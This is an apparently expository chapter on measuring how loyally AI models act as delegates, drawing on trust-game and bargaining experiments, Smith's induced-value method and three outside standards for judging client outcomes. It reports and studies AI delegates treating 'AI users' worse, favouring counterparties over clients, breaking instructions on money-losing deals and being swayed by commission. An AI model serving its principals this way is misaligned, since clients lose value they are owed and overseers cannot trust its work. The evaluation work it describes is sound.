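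#### The same money, a different partner

Kumar and colleagues also varied the other player in a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to the other player. The amount sent is tripled, and the other player may send some of it back. They gave the model a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had been generous.

The copy that had read about exploitative users sent $7.30 on average when the prompt called this player a person, but only $3.70 when it said "a regular user of AI assistants". The copy that had read about helpful users sent about $8.60 in both cases. Concern for its own payoff doesn't easily explain why the first copy sent the AI user less, because both copies, when asked, expected to get back about $15 from the AI user if they sent the full $10.

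A second comparison kept the record of past exchanges the same and changed whether a person or a random device controlled the return. After ten exchanges that had gone badly for the sender, the suspicious copy sent $0.08 to the person and $7.19 to the device. The more trusting copy sent $4.30 to the person and $5.40 to the device.

These games come closer than the token experiment to changing only one thing, because the prompts don't ask the model to guess the other player's tastes. A label for the other party can greatly change what a model does with money. Deliberate training produced the largest effects, so ordinary models may react less strongly. But a delegate's clients are nearly always users of AI assistants, so a baseline for how the model treats "a person" may not describe how it treats those clients.

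The task choices also make a gap of zero hard to interpret. An assistant that would rather help its user than itself may make its best purchases for the client, so the purchases it makes for itself are too low a standard. If training then weakens its concern for users until it ranks them level with everyone else, the gap between self and client should shrink towards zero. An evaluator would record this as an improvement, although the client is getting worse service than before.

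## Baselines that do not rest on the model's own preferences

An evaluator who still wanted to use the self-choice baseline could try it on Claude Opus 5, for which Mikaelson and colleagues measured both quantities she needs. The model's certainty equivalent was about 1.1 tokens lower when it chose for a person than when it chose for itself. In a separate test, its certainty equivalent when choosing for itself changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

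The gambles are comparable because both tests used an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts that rose one token at a time. But the tests were separate experiments, so we can compare the sizes of their effects but can't treat them as parts of one measurement.

Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% intervals don't overlap. They run from 8.96 to 9.20 for the model's own tokens and from 7.86 to 8.11 for a person's. But if presentation has the same effect whoever benefits, a careless evaluator who showed the amounts together for one beneficiary and separately for the other would measure a gap of about 2.6 tokens or about −0.4, depending on which beneficiary got which format. The negative gap would reverse her conclusion about whether Opus 5 is more cautious for a person.

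Mikaelson and colleagues avoided this mistake by presenting each choice on its own and in both orders, for every beneficiary. A presentation effect therefore cancels if it is equal on both sides. Nobody knows whether it is equal, because the researchers tested changes of presentation only on the model's choices for itself.

### When a gap is large enough to count

This suggests that a gap between self and client should count only if it exceeds the spread that irrelevant changes produce, under several prompts and personas. If the evaluator knows only how far such changes move the self-choice, she has to use that figure as the spread, and Opus 5's gap of 1.1 doesn't count because it is smaller than 1.46.

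That is a crude way to apply the rule because it ignores possible cancellation. She would do better to measure the self-choice and the client's choice under every version of the prompt and see how much the gap between them varies. Suppose she uses two formats and two personas, with the same persona on both sides of each comparison. If the four gaps are 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3 tokens, they average 1.1 and differ by at most 0.4, so the gap counts. If they are 2.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 1.9, the average is still 1.1, but the spread is 2.6, so the average means very little.

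A larger gap is not necessarily more stable when the wording changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gap is only 0.4 tokens, but its self-choices hardly changed in the wording tests. Kimi K3 has the largest gap, at 1.8 tokens, but Mikaelson and colleagues didn't include it in those tests, so we don't know whether its gap depends on the format.

Even a gap that passes may come from a guess about what people want rather than from disloyalty. An evaluator could rule this out by choosing the preferences of both the model and the client herself.

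### Giving the chooser its wants

Economists who run laboratory markets have a similar problem with people. To test whether a market reaches the predicted price, they need to know what each buyer would be willing to pay, but they can't observe people's tastes. Vernon Smith's 1976 paper *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* set out a solution, in which the experimenter determines what a good is worth to each buyer by paying them a set amount for it.

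Suppose the experimenter promises a participant $40 for a worthless token, which she has to buy from another participant. If she pays p, she earns 40 − p. Let V be the value she puts on money. She gains from buying if

V(40 − p) > V(0)

As long as V rises with money, this is true whenever p is below 40 and false whenever it is above 40. Her wealth and her plans for the money don't matter. The experimenter now knows that her willingness to pay is $40, which is an assigned value.

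The 1976 paper relies mainly on the assumption that people prefer more money to less, and warns that effort, enjoyment of the game and concern for other participants can interfere. In a 1982 paper, Smith developed these points into a set of conditions, including four that concern the participant's rewards:

- She always prefers more of the reward to less (nonsatiation).
- What she earns depends on what she does, in a way she understands (saliency).
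- The reward outweighs whatever else she cares about in the experiment, such as boredom or a wish to be kind (dominance).
- She knows only her own rewards, so she can't base her choices on what others earn (privacy).

With a language model, the experimenter usually replaces the payment with a sentence such as "this item is worth 40 to you". Privacy is then easy to arrange, since a model has access only to the values in its prompt and whatever it can infer from the bargaining. Saliency holds only in part, because the model receives no payment, although the prompt can state exactly how the score depends on the price.

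Nonsatiation is the most doubtful condition. If V is flat because money makes no difference to the chooser, then V(40 − p) equals V(0) at every price, and the assigned value implies no willingness to pay. The experimenter can try to fix this with another instruction. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, gave a seller running on Gemini 1.0 Ultra a minimum acceptable price and told it that its goal was to sell for as much as possible. In early trials, their agents tended to compromise on this limit and sometimes treated it as a target. The problem nearly disappeared after the researchers stated several times in the prompt that the limit was absolute.

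That model is now very old, and Deng and colleagues expected later ones to need fewer reminders. But an assigned value gives a paid participant something to want, so she has a reason to avoid selling at a loss even if nobody reminds her. For a model, the assigned value is a task, so its behaviour depends on how well it carries out tasks.

Dominance is also uncertain, because the task may not override other behaviors the model learned in training. A model that tends to be agreeable may give away part of a score it has no use for. Bargaining experiments with assigned values provide some evidence on how often this happens.

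### Trading chips for money or for nothing

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns offering trades, nine in all. Each person played two games, one of which counted for real money. People earned $12.24 on average, including a fixed $4.

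People played only against other people. The researchers then replayed the same games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same values in their prompts but no money. They also programmed Bayesian agents, which update their beliefs about the other players' values after each response and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves.

In the games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and the language models achieved up to 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80%. The models offered cautious trades that left other players a good share of the gain, and other models usually accepted them. People's offers looked fairer but were refused more often, and the Bayesian agents' selfish offers were often refused too.

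Qian and colleagues assigned everyone's preferences, so they argue that differences in behaviour must come from the agents themselves. This is persuasive about the people, who presumably wanted the cash, but less so about the models. A cautious offer could come from a model that wants the assigned dollars and bargains badly, or from one that bargains well enough but also wants to please the other player. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the second involves a preference that the researchers didn't assign.

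### One contract, three companies' models

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran a larger experiment with newer models. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over the number of units and the total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the buyer takes 70 units for $3,000 and resells them all, the buyer makes $1,200 and the seller makes $900. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is $2,100, of which the buyer gets 57%.

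The main experiment had nine models bargain against copies of themselves in 2,160 negotiations. The assigned values were the same for every model, but the buyer's average share of the surplus was very different:

| Company | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 70% |

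When a model plays itself, a high share for the buyer could mean that the model is a strong buyer or that it is a weak seller. Liang and Xu therefore matched the companies' strongest models against each other. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two, so much of the buyer's 91% share in Qwen's self-play probably comes from poor selling. Gemini 3 Pro, which split the surplus almost evenly in self-play, took 67% when it bought from the others.

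Liang and Xu warn that the shares describe behaviour under one set of prompts, not a general bias. When agents could exchange only numbers, for example, GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 42% to 51%. So assigning values doesn't remove format effects, and an evaluator still has to check whether a gap is larger than those effects.

She also has to specify how much value a deal loses with each round of delay. The prompts gave each side a discount factor, such as 0.9 for a 10% loss per round or 0.4 for a 60% loss. On average, buyers got 40% of the surplus when they were the impatient side and 71% when the seller was. A buyer who is told only that an item is worth 40 has to guess how much waiting matters, and the guess may change depending on who benefits from the deal.

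The results also bear on Smith's conditions. The weakest models of the three companies accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although the prompt told them not to. The middle models did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. In 109 of the 138 money-losing contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The models may have miscalculated or failed to follow the instruction, but either way the assigned value didn't determine their choice.

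All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts for self-interested bargainers. This could reflect a preference for fairness that competes with the assigned profit, though fairness affects how people bargain too, or it could be a way of coping with a hard calculation. Both sides knew the seller's cost, the resale price and each other's patience, so Smith's privacy condition held only for the buyer's information about demand. A model aiming for an even split therefore had most of the information it needed.

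### Forty to you, forty to your client

Assigned values make the comparison between self and client cleaner. An evaluator tells a model in one prompt that an item is worth 40 to the model itself, and in another that the item is worth 40 to its client. In both cases the seller is a simple program that starts at 50, lowers its price by a fixed amount after each counteroffer and never goes below 25.

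Suppose the model pays 28 when buying an item for itself and 31 when buying it for its client. The item's value and the information about it are the same in both cases, so the terms for tastes and information in the earlier accounting of the gap should be zero. If the difference of 3 exceeds the spread from changes in wording, it would measure how much less loyalty or effort the client gets.

This works only if the model takes both prompts equally seriously. The second resembles ordinary work, since real clients often tell a delegate what something is worth to them. The first requires the model to act as if it had a use for the item. If the model doesn't take this seriously, it may pay 38 for itself and 31 for the client, and appear devoted to the client when it was only careless with an imaginary benefit.

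The evaluator can check whether a model has adopted an assigned value by making take-it-or-leave-it offers. A model that has adopted a value of 40 should accept a price of 39 and refuse 41, whether it is buying for itself or for someone else. If the evaluator raises the assigned value to 60, the highest price the model accepts should rise by 20 in both cases. If that price hardly moves when the item is for the model, the evaluator has no self-choice baseline to compare with the model's choices for others.

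Even when both assignments work, the comparison misses any preference that the model acts on in both conditions. A model that likes to leave the seller a decent profit might pay 31 whether it is buying for itself or for the client, when a few more counteroffers would have lowered the price to 25. The comparison would then show no gap, even though the client overpaid by 6.

Like the token experiments, this setup has no conflict of interest so far. The evaluator could add one by telling the model that it keeps a tenth of the price as commission. If the price it pays for the client then rises from 31 to 35, the commission is the likely reason. But the effect may be small because the model doesn't care about imaginary money, so a small effect wouldn't show that the model would resist a temptation that did matter to it.

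### Three standards from outside the model

An evaluator can also compare the client's result with something other than the model's own purchase. Each alternative lets the evaluator detect a different kind of bad service.

| Standard | What it detects | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated best outcome | Any loss, including mistakes the model would make for itself | Known values and rules, and a prediction of how the other side behaves | The best outcome may be unreachable, or the other side may not behave as predicted |
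| Same delegate, different clients | Better service for some clients than for others | Clients with the same values, role and instructions | Equally bad service for everyone looks fine |
| The principal's own choice | Choices she wouldn't have made | Her own well-informed choices in similar cases | She may choose badly or inconsistently |

#### The calculated best outcome

In the chip game, a computer finds the largest possible total gain by maximising the combined value of everyone's chips, without creating or destroying any chips or leaving anyone worse off than at the start. In a simplified game, Ann and Ben each hold ten blue and ten green chips. Blue chips are worth $0.20 to Ann and $0.90 to Ben, so the best outcome is for Ben to get all of Ann's blue chips, which creates a gain of 10 × $0.70 = $7.

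This standard doesn't determine how many green chips Ben should pay. If he pays four, worth $2, Ann gains nothing and Ben gains $7. If he pays all ten, worth $5, Ann gains $3 and Ben gains $4. The total is $7 in both cases, so a client needs a standard for her own share, because a delegate could reach 100% of the best total and still leave her with nothing.

Qian and colleagues also point out that players with private values are unlikely to reach the best total, because no way of bargaining can guarantee it while giving everyone a reason to be honest about those values. A score of 62% therefore doesn't mean the delegates fell 38% short of the best total through disloyalty or stupidity.

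Liang and Xu's standard does cover each side's share, because they calculate how fully rational players would bargain. When the buyer is much less patient than the seller, rational play gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus. The models acting for buyers got 40%, so by this standard they did three times as well as expected. But the sellers' delegates were copies of the same models and settled for much less than rational sellers would, so a tougher buyer might have got 60%.

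The calculation also depends on how much the client loses by waiting. Ignoring delay, Liang and Xu's models captured 95% of the possible surplus. With the assigned discount factors, they captured only 66%, because they took almost three rounds on average, while rational players would need 1.25. A client who doesn't mind waiting another minute for her agent could reasonably ignore the 66% figure.

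A programmed seller solves several of these problems. If the evaluator knows that the program will go down to 25 and that the delegate loses nothing by waiting, then she knows that 25 is the best price available from this seller and that a delegate that pays 31 has cost its client 6. She still doesn't know whether the loss comes from disloyalty, laziness or a lack of skill. Telling the delegate to bargain as hard as it can may separate a lack of skill from the other two.

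#### The same delegate with different clients

A delegate that pays $870 for Maria's laptop and $820 for Tom's may be favouring Tom. If the two clients have the same assigned value, budget and deadline, and the evaluator changes only the name or a short description, the comparison doesn't depend on the model's own preferences. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar trust game, in which calling someone an AI user instead of a person could halve the amount a specially trained model sent.

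The clients being compared also need to have the same role, either both buyers or both sellers. When Qwen3-Max bargained with Gemini 3 Pro, it got 61% of the surplus for a buyer but only 21% for a seller, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Gemini got 79% for a buyer and 39% for a seller in the same matches, also a difference of about 40 points. The two differences have to be equal, because whatever one side doesn't get goes to the other. They measure how much better buyers did than sellers in these matches, so they can't show which model favours buyers.

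Real clients cause another problem, since they write their own instructions. Qian and colleagues describe a marketplace experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote the prompts for the agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Someone who writes "get me a good price" will probably do worse than someone who names her limit and asks for three counteroffers, even if the delegate is equally loyal to both. An evaluator who wants to assess the delegate therefore has to write the instructions herself.

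This standard would detect an adviser who kept the good funds for his friends, but it can't detect the problem with the Canadian financial advisers, who gave all their clients much the same bad advice.

#### The principal's own choice

The most direct standard for Maria's delegate is what Maria would have chosen. If her own certainty equivalent for the token gamble is 8, Opus 5's figure of 7.98 when choosing for a person nearly matches it, however the model chooses with its own tokens. This standard comes closest to what agency cost means, and is the only one of the three that tests whether the delegate understands her tastes.

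But Maria probably hired a delegate because it knows more about laptops than she does. If she would have picked a worse laptop, the delegate was right to choose differently. The evaluator can reduce this problem by giving Maria the same information and plenty of time, though Maria then has to do the work that delegation was supposed to save her. The evaluator would also need more than one answer from Maria, since people's risk preferences vary a lot from one test to the next.

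The people in the chip game provide this standard for bargaining, because they played the same roles as the models. However, they were strangers with assigned values, so their results show how well people typically trade, not what a particular client would want. A delegate that matches their 59% may also have done so by making concessions that those players would have refused.

A client's own choices are most useful for learning what she wants, and a programmed seller for testing whether the delegate got it for her. Suppose Maria's choices among laptops at different prices show that one model is worth $950 to her. The evaluator gives the delegate that figure and has it bargain with a program that will accept as little as $800. The delegate pays $870, which is $70 more than necessary. It also pays $870 for Tom, who values the laptop at $950 too, so it isn't favouring him over Maria. When the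 evaluator tells it to bargain as hard as possible, it pays $800. It could therefore have got Maria the lower price all along, and she can save $70 by adding that instruction to her prompt.
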